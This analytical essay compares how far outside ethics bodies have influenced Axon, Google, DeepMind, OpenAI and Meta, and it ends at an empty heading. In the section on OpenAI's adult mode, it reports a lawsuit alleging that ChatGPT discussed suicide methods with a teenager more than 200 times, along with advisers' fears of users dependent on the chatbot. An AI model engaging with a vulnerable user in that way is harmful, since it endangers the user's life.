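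Reports differ on whether the pause or the resignations came first. Barrett (2022), in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*, dates Smith's announcement of the pause to Sunday 5 June and the resigning members' statement to Monday 6 June. The Associated Press dated both to Monday and said the pause came after the resignations. Both versions can be right if members privately told Axon they were leaving before they published their statement. Smith's announcement supports this reading. In it he complained that members had "chosen to withdraw", so Axon knew of at least some departures when it paused the project.

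Techdirt's *Company That Turned 'Excited Delirium' Into A Thing Thinks It Can Prevent* (2022) credited the resignations with forcing Axon to reconsider. The timing makes that plausible. The 8–4 vote had not stopped the company, but it retreated within three days of an announcement its chief executive had been defending in the press. Smith credited the public discussion instead, and other critics had objected too. The two causes are hard to separate because the board had joined that discussion by publicly condemning the plan. Axon also gave up little by pausing, since it had no Taser drone to sell and had promised only a proof of concept by the following year.

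### After the board

The ethics board disbanded soon after the resignations. In September 2022 Axon created an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. Axon calls the council independent, but an Axon executive vice president led it, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*. Axon writes in *Our commitment to responsible innovation* that the council reviews "a limited number of early stage products per year". In 2023 The Markup found no public reports or operating principles for the council on Axon's website. Axon later published a report on the council's work in 2023, and in 2024 it merged that publication into a wider report that also covered the company's own staff.

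The Markup also found that Axon appeared to have removed the old board's reports from its website. Their old web address led instead to Smith's letter about pausing the drone. The public can still read the reports because the Policing Project, which had staffed the board, kept its own copies.

The drone pause was short. By January 2023, according to Friedman and colleagues, Smith was talking to teachers, policymakers and the public to win acceptance for armed drones. That April the company wrote about adding "less-lethal" weapons to robots in the longer term, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. Sky-Hero already sold a device that distracts people with a noise as loud as a semiautomatic rifle. When the Jubitz Family Foundation asked other shareholders to vote to end the Taser drone project, Axon replied that drones combined with better handheld Tasers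 might prevent up to 72% of fatal police shootings. Axon did not share the analysis behind that figure with The Markup.

In September 2023, a spokesperson said the Taser drone was part of Axon's research and development and not yet for sale. The spokesperson said interest was highest in "areas of public safety" where the drone could protect officers and the public, but didn't say whether any school district wanted one. If Axon has quietly given up on putting the drone in schools, that would matter more than the pause, but the company has not credited the board with that decision.

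Axon's drone business has grown a lot since then. In November 2026 it agreed to invest $1.2 billion in Skydio, an American drone maker, and to become its exclusive distributor to public-safety agencies in the United States and Canada, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026). The two companies offer a service in which police send drones to emergencies as first responders. *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in U.S* (Roebuck, 2026) reports that Axon says the service has cut response times to priority calls by as much as 65%. The deal would give Axon many more potential customers for a Taser drone, though it isn't evidence that the company has revived that product.

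### Facial recognition returns in Edmonton

In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing facial recognition on Axon body cameras. About 50 officers wore the cameras, and the software compared the recorded faces with watch lists of 7,065 people. Officers received no alerts on the street, and trained staff reviewed possible matches afterwards.

Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" and not a product launch. He said Axon had paused in 2019 because the technology wasn't ready, and that it had since become "significantly more accurate". Friedman called a pilot "a great idea", but objected that Axon had "found an agency willing to go ahead" without disclosing its evaluations and without any debate by legislators or the public.

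Smith's defence is consistent with his 2019 promise, which ruled out only commercial products on cameras, and only for the time being. The board had also never asked for the permanent ban that the 42 groups wanted. But it had set conditions, and Associated Press reporting and Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* show how far the trial met them.

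| What the board wanted in 2019 | What happened in Edmonton |
|---|---|
| Far greater accuracy in real conditions | Smith reported large improvements, but Axon had not disclosed its evaluations when the trial began |
| Equal accuracy across groups | Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle can reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people |
| Evidence of a benefit | The trial tested whether the equipment worked, and a fault stopped all matching for a week |
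| An open, democratic decision before adoption | The city's police commission reviewed the plan in September 2025 and did not object. The public learned of it in December |

Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, said the police needed to complete her office's privacy review even for a pilot. The police replied that they only had to submit an assessment, not wait for her response, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. They had submitted it on the day they announced the trial.

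By spring 2026 it was public that Axon had used software from another company, Corsight AI, in the trial. Axon had earlier declined to name the supplier. The police commission's chair expected the police to provide a report before taking any further step. In October, Axon (2026) announced a new camera, the Body 5, with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models. The announced features include scanning a driver's licence to check for warrants, but not facial recognition. The extra power is also meant for "future AI features", so the camera may make facial recognition easier to add later.

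Axon kept face matching off cameras in the field for almost six and a half years, including the last three, when the board was gone. That is a long time for a company to follow an advisory body's recommendation, although for some of those years the technology wasn't good enough to sell anyway. When Axon returned to face matching, no outside board had the old board's right to ask detailed questions and publish its conclusions, so Friedman had to ask for the evidence through the press.

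## Why have other outside ethics bodies closed or lost members?

Most of Axon's advisers resigned over the Taser drone after four years of working with the company. Google closed its best-known outside council after nine days. Other bodies have closed or lost members for reasons unrelated to any particular advice, so a closure by itself is poor evidence that a company ignored its advisers.

### Google's council of 2019

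On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to consider difficult questions raised by the company's AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named eight members, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti and the former diplomat William Burns. They would meet four times that year, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions. The positions were unpaid, according to Futurism. Google did not promise to show the council products before launch or to respond to its advice.

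Two of the appointments were controversial. Staff objected to Kay Coles James, president of the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, because of her comments about transgender people and the foundation's scepticism about climate change. The appointment of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, revived an argument inside Google about military uses of AI, according to Vox reporting excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*.

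Four days after the announcement, Acquisti said he had declined the invitation, and staff started a petition against James the next day, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019). Common Dreams (2019) reported that nearly 2,500 Google employees and more than 300 outside experts and advocates signed it. The petitioners argued that by appointing James, Google "elevates and endorses her views", according to ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*. Floridi, who had accepted a place, said it was "a grave error" to ask for James's advice and hoped she would resign, according to Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019). On 4 April Google closed the whole council, saying it couldn't "function as we wanted" in the current environment.

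The episode shows that employees, with some outside help, could end a council in days, even though they had asked Google to remove only one member. A board increases trust in a company only among people who respect the board's members. Google said it wanted diverse perspectives, but an appointment that might have reassured conservatives led many of its own staff to lose confidence in the company.

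Google closed the council before it had advised on anything, so there is no way to tell whether Google would have listened to it. The protesters objected to who would be giving the advice, and some also doubted the company's motives. Meredith Whittaker, an AI researcher, praised colleagues for demanding something better than "ethics-washing that makes room for bigotry". She may have been right about the motives, but the council closed too soon to test them.

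### DeepMind's ethics board

Google had agreed to an ethics board once before, when it bought the London AI lab DeepMind in January 2014. For years DeepMind refused to say who was on it, what it discussed or whether it had met, according to a Guardian article copied on the blog page *deep mind* (2018). The newspaper asked repeatedly and got one answer on the record, from DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, Demis Hassabis, at a press conference in January 2016: "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well."

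*DeepMind and Google*, Hal Hodson's 2019 investigation for The Economist's magazine 1843, described a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to an unnamed source, it gave the board control of any artificial general intelligence (a program that can do intellectual tasks at least as well as a person) that DeepMind created. On paper, that is far more power than an advisory board has. But another source said that all three of DeepMind's founders sat on the board, so it was at least partly made up of insiders. Its main purpose seems to have been to protect DeepMind from Google. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

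Outsiders attended at least one early DeepMind meeting, and the company came to regret it. A LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, a book about Hassabis and DeepMind, quotes its account of a gathering at Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. The reviewer identifies the gathering as a meeting of DeepMind's safety board. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans and then backed OpenAI, a new competitor. According to the book, Hassabis was angry that they had used what they heard "to double-cross him". That experience gives a company a reason to keep outsiders away from its plans, even if it has no objection to ethical advice.

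In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that a different body, "staffed mostly by senior Google executives", would oversee DeepMind's future work. According to The Verge, the newspaper did not mention what had happened to the original board. There is no public record of the board changing any decision, or of when it stopped meeting, if it did.

### The reviewers of DeepMind Health

DeepMind gave outsiders much more freedom in its health division, which was building Streams, an app that alerts hospital staff when a patient may have a sudden kidney injury. Mustafa Suleyman, the co-founder who led the division, personally chose nine unpaid reviewers. According to the first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), members signed no confidentiality agreement and could speak freely to journalists. They set their own agenda and hired experts without DeepMind's approval.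 DeepMind gave them a budget of £50,000 and agreed to pay more when they spent £59,315. In return, they had to publish a report every year. Hetan Shah, who ran the Royal Statistical Society, urged other companies handling sensitive data to do something similar, according to the Science Media Centre.

DeepMind (2017) wrote that it had invited the reviewers "long before any regulatory or media criticism", which, if true, favours the influence account. The panel's report gives this claim some support, since it dates the panel's announcement to February 2016, two months before New Scientist criticised DeepMind's data agreement with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust. But the Science Media Centre dates the invitations to June, after the criticism. Perhaps DeepMind announced the panel first and filled it later.

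The reviewers started too late to influence the division's most controversial decision. In late 2015 the Royal Free hospital trust had sent DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients so that it could test Streams. The British data-protection regulator ruled in July 2017 that the trust had broken the law. That same week the reviewers published their own legal advice, which said that DeepMind had only processed the data on the hospital's behalf and that the hospital was responsible for any breach of data-protection law. medConfidential, a campaign group, accused them of giving DeepMind an alibi. It pointed out that DeepMind had used none of the existing ways to test such software without confidential records. The reviewers also didn't seem entirely sure how DeepMind used AI on health data, according to Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data*.

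The reviewers' influence is easiest to see in the details of the app. Specialists they hired found eleven security weaknesses, ten minor and one of medium severity. Other specialists thought a button marked "Will you see this person" needed more work and wanted the app to warn users when it lost its signal. A year later, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) reported that DeepMind had replaced the button's ambiguous yes-or-no answer with three options, developed the warning and dealt with the security problems. DeepMind had also published new hospital contracts, as the reviewers had asked. The reviewers saw the greatest change in DeepMind's work with patients and the public, though some of that had begun before their first report.

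DeepMind answered the first report point by point in DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers Annual Report 2017 DMH Response* (2017), but did not accept every point. When the reviewers raised the risk of spreading infection on phones, for example, DeepMind replied that this was a matter for hospitals. Publishing these replies counts somewhat in DeepMind's favour, but most of the changes required little of it. The reviewers deserve credit mainly for finding faults that DeepMind had missed.

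The reviewers gave harder advice in their second report. They asked whether Alphabet, Google's parent company, could order DeepMind Health to do something it had promised not to do, and whether the steps DeepMind had taken beyond its legal duties could "all be ended". They recommended that DeepMind find ways to make such promises reliable even if its managers or owners changed their minds. In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) promised more clarity about the contracts that already bound the company but offered no new protection for promises outside those contracts.

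Five months later, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice, according to documents Hodson cites. Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". DeepMind argued that the move did not break this promise, because contracts would transfer only with the hospitals' consent and Google could not use the data for its other products. In June, the reviewers had already asked DeepMind to explain in simple language what a similar promise on its website meant, since one of its research projects was going to use Google's cloud storage.

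DeepMind ended the panel as part of the move. A spokesperson said the panel had been designed for a British entity and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for a global effort, according to MacSurfer. According to BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*, the panel's former chair, Julian Huppert, was confident that Google would handle the data judiciously, but privacy campaigners called the transfer a breach of public trust.

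Mike Bracken, one of the reviewers, resigned in December 2017. Several people told Hodson that he left because he feared the panel was more for show than for oversight. He had asked Suleyman to give members the powers of non-executive directors, the outsiders who sit on a company's legal board, and Suleyman reportedly scoffed. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. Huppert thought the panel's freedom to speak made it "more radical governance" than Bracken acknowledged. The panel could publish anything it liked, but the 2018 report listed Bracken among the members whom new reviewers would replace without saying why he had left, and the public learned of the dispute over the panel's powers from a journalist.

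### Access Now and the Partnership on AI

Large technology companies, including Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, formed the Partnership on AI in 2016 as a forum for themselves and others. By 2020 it had more than 100 member organisations, over half of them nonprofit, civic or human-rights groups. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, joined in about 2019. It wrote in *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that it hoped to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights.

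Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI (PAI) in October 2020. It wrote in its letter that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies", and that the Partnership had not encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. The two also disagreed about policy. Access Now wanted governments to ban facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. The Partnership, whose members included both sellers of facial recognition and campaigners against it, took no position.

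Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing an industry takes time and that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years. In VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI*, she described early signs of influence. Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a contest, overseen by the Partnership, to detect deepfakes (realistic fake videos and images). She also believed the Partnership's work on fairness and transparency had affected how companies handled those problems internally, but she declined to name the companies.

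Her examples are weak evidence. Entering a contest requires little of a large company, and nobody can check a change at an unnamed company. Member companies' most expensive concession that year came in June 2020, when Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of facial recognition to American police. They probably did so because of the enormous protests about policing at the time, and the Partnership had not asked them to. Access Now's letter isn't conclusive either. Access Now had been a member for about a year and might have missed changes inside companies. It also wanted a ban that a forum including the sellers was always unlikely to support.

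### What the bodies could do and who could close them

| Body | Who chose and paid the members | What they could publish | Access before decisions | Who could close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council | Google chose them. They were unpaid | General lessons. Google planned a summary of discussions | Google promised discussion of hard problems, but no sight of products before launch | Google |
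| DeepMind's ethics board | Not public. The three founders reportedly sat on it | Not public. No report is known | Reported control of future general AI | Not public. Presumably Google and DeepMind could agree to change the contract |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers | Suleyman chose the first nine. They were unpaid until 2018, when DeepMind agreed to £6,157 a year each | Anything, though from 2018 they gave five working days' notice outside the annual report | Wide access to contracts, systems and staff, but no stated right to be consulted first | DeepMind |
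| Partnership on AI | Organisations joined as members | Members could criticise it publicly. Its own papers rarely named contributors | No stated right to see member companies' plans | Probably no single company, since it is a separate nonprofit |

The health reviewers had the strongest terms of any body whose work the public can examine, but those terms still left the important decisions to the company. The 2018 agreement shows how sensible changes can reduce independence. The reviewers had said that unpaid work was unsustainable, and a few days' notice lets a company correct mistakes. But DeepMind also kept the final say over new members, so it would be paying people who might criticise it and choosing their successors.

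None of these companies is known to have closed an ethics body because it disliked the advice. Google closed its council to end a protest, and DeepMind closed its health panel during a reorganisation. Axon came closest, since it overrode its ethics board, but the members chose to leave.

Google may have used the reorganisation to drop a critic, since the reviewers had warned about interference from Alphabet only months before. But DeepMind had just agreed to pay the reviewers and had appointed three new ones, which it probably wouldn't have done if it was planning to get rid of the panel. Google's later actions count more against it. If the panel was too British, Google could have added reviewers from other countries and kept the same terms. It talked about restructuring the panel, but by April 2019 it was reportedly disbanding it, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review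 panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*. Google probably dropped the reviewers more because it saw little reason to keep them than because it minded their advice.

The resignations are more useful evidence than the closures. Bracken and Access Now had each seen how their ethics body worked, and left because they doubted it had enough power or effect. But people who resign are not representative of all members, and Huppert, who had the same access as Bracken, came to the opposite view.

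Hassabis now favours an outside body that no single company would control. In July 2026 he proposed an industry-funded American standards organisation with a majority of independent board members, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). At first, companies would volunteer their most advanced models for safety testing up to 30 days before release. Later, they could deploy a model in the United States only if it passed. Google could not close such a body by reorganising a division, but until the tests became compulsory, any company could stop sending it models.

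## Did OpenAI's well-being council stop ChatGPT's adult mode?

Google closed its 2019 council before it could give any advice. By contrast, the members of OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI reportedly all opposed an "adult mode" in January 2026 that would let ChatGPT write erotica. OpenAI put the feature on hold indefinitely in March. The council probably strengthened the case against adult mode but didn't stop it alone. OpenAI kept working on the feature after hearing the objection, and by March it had several other reasons to give it up.

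### From a lawsuit to a council

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). In September the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer-protection regulator, opened an inquiry into how chatbots from OpenAI and other companies could affect children and teenagers.

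OpenAI first described the council on 2 September, a week after the lawsuit, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). OpenAI said it had begun convening the experts earlier that year, so by its account the lawsuit did not prompt the idea. The council would advise on products, research and policy, while OpenAI "remains accountable for the choices we make".

On 14 October OpenAI formally launched the council. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists eight members, including Andrew Przybylski of Oxford and Sara Johansen of Stanford. OpenAI promised regular check-ins and said it would share the results of the work, but it did not promise to follow the council's advice, reply to it or publish it. Unlike OpenAI's board of directors and its safety committee, the council had no power to hold back a release.

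Hours later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The council had held its first formal session only the week before, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI consulted it first. Altman argued that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults" and kept to that position when people criticised him, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*.

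### What the advisers objected to

OpenAI missed the December date. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026*, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that month that adult mode would arrive in the first quarter of 2026 because the company first wanted to get better at predicting users' ages. The council's January meeting came too late to have caused this first delay.

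Everything public about that meeting comes from the press, chiefly a Wall Street Journal story based on interviews with anonymous insiders. Summaries of the story agree that the members were unanimous but differ on whether they took a formal vote. The Decoder adds that OpenAI had already told the members it planned to go ahead despite their concerns. If so, OpenAI was not asking the council whether to build adult mode.

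Council members feared that erotic conversations would make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. One mentioned users who had killed themselves after becoming intensely attached to the chatbot, and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI employees also worried about compulsive use, increasingly extreme content and users neglecting real relationships. More accurate age checks wouldn't resolve these concerns, which apply to adults as much as to teenagers. But nobody had good evidence of how common such dependence would be, and adults could reasonably argue that they should be free to take the risk.

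The council also expected minors to get in. OpenAI planned to rely on software that estimates a user's age from how they use ChatGPT. At one point this software reportedly mistook about 12% of minors for adults, and about 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week:

0.12 × 100 million = 12 million minors.

That is how many minors could have opened adult mode in a given week, whether or not they would have used it. If one in ten had used it, 1.2 million minors would have had erotic conversations. OpenAI would have needed an error rate under 1% to keep the number with access below a million.

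OpenAI could have made the check stricter by treating doubtful cases as minors, but that would have shut out more adults. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If 100 million of them were minors, about 800 million were adults, and a check that wrongly restricted 5% of those adults would have affected 40 million people. OpenAI replied that its software performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Even if that is true, an error rate that is normal for the industry lets in millions of minors when a product has this many users.

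### The delays and the shelving

In early March OpenAI postponed adult mode again, this time without setting a new date. A spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on "work that is a higher priority for more users", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*. The spokesperson added that OpenAI still believed in treating adults like adults, but that "getting the experience right" would take more time. The company also acknowledged that internal concerns and technical problems had contributed to the delay.

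The Wall Street Journal published its account of the January meeting in mid-March. *OpenAI's X-rated adult mode delayed over safety concerns, report claims* (2026) contrasts that account with an anonymous source's claim to the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI had simply changed its priorities. Both explanations could be true, since a company is more likely to lower a project's priority if the project is also causing trouble.

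About ten days later, on 26 March, Sriram, citing the Financial Times, reported for Reuters that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely. OpenAI confirmed to the Financial Times that the feature was "on hold", according to Business Today's *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely amid safety fears, investor pushback* (2026). The company said it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding what to do. People inside the company had also discussed scrapping the project altogether, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*.

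### Why OpenAI stopped

The best evidence that the council influenced OpenAI is the company's stated reason for dropping adult mode, which was research into emotional attachment. A company that took the council's main objection seriously might promise such research. But employees had raised much the same objection, and a company could also cite research as a respectable reason for dropping a project that had become a nuisance.

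The timing suggests that the council's private advice was not enough to stop adult mode. OpenAI heard the objection in January and was still promising the feature in early March. It gave up the plan only after the press reported the objection. Axon similarly overrode its board's vote on the Taser drone but paused the project within days of a public dispute. No member of OpenAI's council is known to have resigned in protest, though, and the public learned of the disagreement only because insiders talked to a newspaper.

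Employees had more access than the council and objected for longer. Some doubted that erotica fitted OpenAI's stated mission of benefiting humanity, according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). One senior employee left over the issue and told the Financial Times, "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family". Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, lost her job soon after raising concerns about adult mode, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman claims ChatGPT's adult mode will be able to safely relax*. OpenAI says her departure was unrelated to those concerns and followed an allegation of discrimination. She calls the allegation "absolutely false". The council may have made it easier for employees to object, but no public account describes the two groups working together.

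Investors had the most direct power over OpenAI because it depended on them for capital. Some asked why it would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". They had recently watched xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, face worldwide condemnation after people used its Grok chatbot to make fake sexual images of real people, including children. That same week, OpenAI told investors that the lawsuits over users' deaths were among the top risks to its business. Altman had suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue. If the investors were right, though, OpenAI gave up little by shelving adult mode, so the decision is weak evidence that anyone's ethical advice prevailed.

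The council may have affected this calculation too. If OpenAI had launched adult mode after a unanimous warning from its own experts and a user later came to harm, it would have had trouble explaining the warning to a jury. That risk could have worried investors who had no view on the ethics of erotica. This is only a guess, but it is one way the advice OpenAI rejected in January could have become harder to ignore by March.

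The faulty age check explains the first delay well, because OpenAI gave it as the reason, but it explains the shelving less well. The error rate was still above 10% in March, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. But if the age check had been the only problem, OpenAI would have waited until it worked better and would not have needed long-term research on attachment.

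Engineers also struggled to build the feature. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when engineers used data that included it, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. OpenAI had already limited the planned launch to text, ruling out erotic images, voice and video. These problems made adult mode more expensive and must have helped anyone who wanted to drop it, but they don't show that OpenAI could never have solved them.

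Finally, OpenAI was cutting back on what it called "side quests" to concentrate on coding assistants and a "super app" built around ChatGPT. In the same week, it announced the closure of Sora, its video generator. The council's remit also covered Sora, but there is no report of the council opposing Sora. OpenAI closed it even though a planned $1 billion investment from Disney collapsed as a result. A company prepared to lose that much to concentrate on its main products could easily have dropped erotica without the council telling it to. The comparison is imperfect because Sora used enormous computing resources and a text-only adult mode would presumably have needed far less.

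Together, the investors' doubts and the retreat from side products are a better explanation than the council's advice for why OpenAI stopped in late March. Without the council, OpenAI would probably still have shelved adult mode, perhaps somewhat later and with a different public explanation.

### Since the shelving

Adult mode has not returned. In September 2026 it still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and there was no sign of a launch by early December. OpenAI has meanwhile done more to separate teenagers from adults. In August it announced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). OpenAI automatically moves users to this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. It is still unclear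 how well the software catches teenagers who give a false age, according to Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, so the council's worry about minors would still apply if OpenAI revived adult mode.

OpenAI kept consulting the council after the disagreement. In February, it was working with members on a feature that lets an adult choose someone for OpenAI to alert if the user may need support. It later credited the council and a network of more than 260 physicians in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*. The feature could protect people in a crisis, but adding it did not require OpenAI to give up a product.

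The council has also become smaller. By June 2026 OpenAI's web page for the council listed six members, without Johansen or Przybylski. In August OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) quoted a Dr. Sara Johansen as the company's head of mental health and well-being product policy. She appears to be the same person. If so, she probably has more influence over products than she had as an adviser, but less freedom to criticise them in public. Her move would also mean that the council has lost a member who reportedly opposed adult mode. OpenAI has not publicly explained Przybylski's absence, and nothing suggests that it has closed the council.

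### What evidence would settle the question

Most of the evidence that could separate these causes is inside OpenAI.

| Possible cause | What would show that it mattered | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| The council | A memo from before the shelving in which managers cite its warning as a reason to stop | Second-hand accounts of one meeting, and a stated reason that resembles its advice |
| Staff | Records of managers changing the plan after employees objected | Reports of objections and of one departure over the issue |
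| Investors | Dated letters or notes of meetings at which they objected | An account from two unnamed people, with no dates |
| The age check | The error rate OpenAI would have accepted for a launch | Reported rates of about 12% and, later, above 10% |
| Technical difficulty | Tests of how often the models produced illegal scenes | Descriptions from unnamed people, but no rates |
| Retreat from side products | An internal list of projects to cut, with a reason for each | OpenAI's remark about "side quests" and the closure of Sora |

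OpenAI's next decision about adult mode would also help show whether the council had any influence. If the company launched the feature as soon as the age check improved, without publishing any research on attachment, the council's main objection probably had little effect. If it published the research and let the council respond before deciding, that would be stronger evidence that the advice had changed how the company made the decision. Some internal documents might emerge sooner through the lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health, which a California court has combined into one proceeding. However, those cases concern harm that users have already suffered, not a feature that OpenAI never released.

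## Do outside bodies with formal power change more than advisers do?

OpenAI's well-being council could object to adult mode but had no power to stop it. Some other bodies can overrule a company, hold back a release, choose its directors or dismiss its chief executive. They have clearly changed more than advisers where their power is narrow and they use it often, as in decisions on individual Facebook posts. There is much less evidence about the larger powers, partly because their holders seldom use them in public. In one public case, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, but he returned within five days.

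### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board began work in 2020. Its report *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* describes scandals over users' data and hate speech as the background to its creation. Its members are mostly academics, former journalists and people from civil society. Users appeal to the Board when they think Meta was wrong to remove a post or leave it up, and the Board picks a small number of cases. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains that the Board's rulings on those posts are binding, but its advice on Meta's wider rules is not. Meta has promised to carry out every ruling unless doing so would break the law.

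The Oversight Board can overturn Meta's content decisions, and no advisory board has a comparable power. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, for example, it ruled that a deepfake of a British local politician contained hate speech against refugees and overturned Meta's decision to leave it up. But such a ruling places almost no burden on Meta, and it doesn't oblige the company to change the system that made the mistake.

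Meta chose the Board's first co-chairs, who then helped choose the other members. Meta also funds the Board, as Digital Journal notes, but the money passes through a trust. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for how she decided a case. These terms protect members much better than DeepMind's terms protected its health reviewers. But Meta can still change its policies without asking the Board.

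The Board's non-binding recommendations could affect far more people than its rulings. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*, the Board had made 317 recommendations since 2021, and 74% of them, or about 235, were "implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does". The Board calculates this figure but relies on Meta for part of it. The total also includes work that Meta says it was already doing, which the Board didn't cause if Meta is right, and unfinished work that may never be completed.

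By its own count, Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). An appendix from Meta gives the current status of 89 of them.

| Type of recommendation | Complete | In progress | Long term | No further updates | Share complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 50% |
| Enforcement | 7 | 13 | 9 | 1 | 23% |
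| Policy | 6 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 14% |
| All | 21 | 49 | 17 | 2 | 24% |

The 24% in the last row is compatible with the Board's 74%. The other recommendations presumably reached a final status in earlier reports, so the appendix contains an unusually large share of unfinished work. The differences between the rows are more informative. Meta had completed half of the recommendations about transparency but only a seventh of those about policy. This is consistent with a company preferring advice that is easy to carry out, though new rules may also take longer to write.

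Some of the completed changes are substantial. The Board credits its recommendations with getting Meta to label content made or altered with AI. Meta also tells more users when it has removed their posts because a government reported them as illegal. Turner reports that notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram in a year. These changes probably affected more people than anything Axon's board or DeepMind's reviewers achieved, because Meta's platforms are so large.

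Meta has gone years without following some of the Board's other advice. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked Meta to publish figures on how well its election measures worked. Four years later, the Oversight Board (2026) said Meta still published only counts of activity, such as the number of accounts removed. Meanwhile, Meta had removed accounts linked to the "No Kings" protests before the American midterm elections and restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The Board thought Meta's own safeguards should have caught both errors. It has also started to examine how Meta bans accounts, and said one ban raised "serious questions" about due process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026).

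### The changes Meta made without asking

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced its largest change to moderation in years, without having asked the Oversight Board for a formal opinion. Meta would end its US fact-checking programme, loosen its rules on hateful conduct and rely less on automatic removal. Community notes, which users write to add context to posts, would replace the fact-checkers. That April, the Board criticised Meta for acting hastily, outside its normal procedure, and without saying publicly whether it had studied the effects on human rights.

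Meta made the decision that mattered most without consulting the Board, which had spent four years advising on these subjects. Meta was not required to consult it. The Board's binding power over individual posts didn't help, because Meta had changed the rules that apply to all posts.

Meta did ask the Oversight Board for advice before taking community notes to other countries. The Board warned that the notes could contribute to harm in places with repressive governments, violent political divisions, large disinformation networks or risky elections. In September 2026, after Meta had announced tests in 16 Latin American countries, the Oversight Board (2026) said that some of those countries had these problems. It appreciated that Meta was testing carefully before expanding, as the Board had recommended. But Meta had not yet sent the first report the Board had asked for, on how Meta would judge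 the risks in each country. The Board also wanted data on how the notes were working in the United States before Meta expanded them further.

Meta gave the Board some influence by asking early, though perhaps not much, since Meta might well have tested the notes first anyway. If Meta left a country out because of the Board's list of risks, that would be better evidence of the Board's influence.

### OpenAI's board and its chief executive

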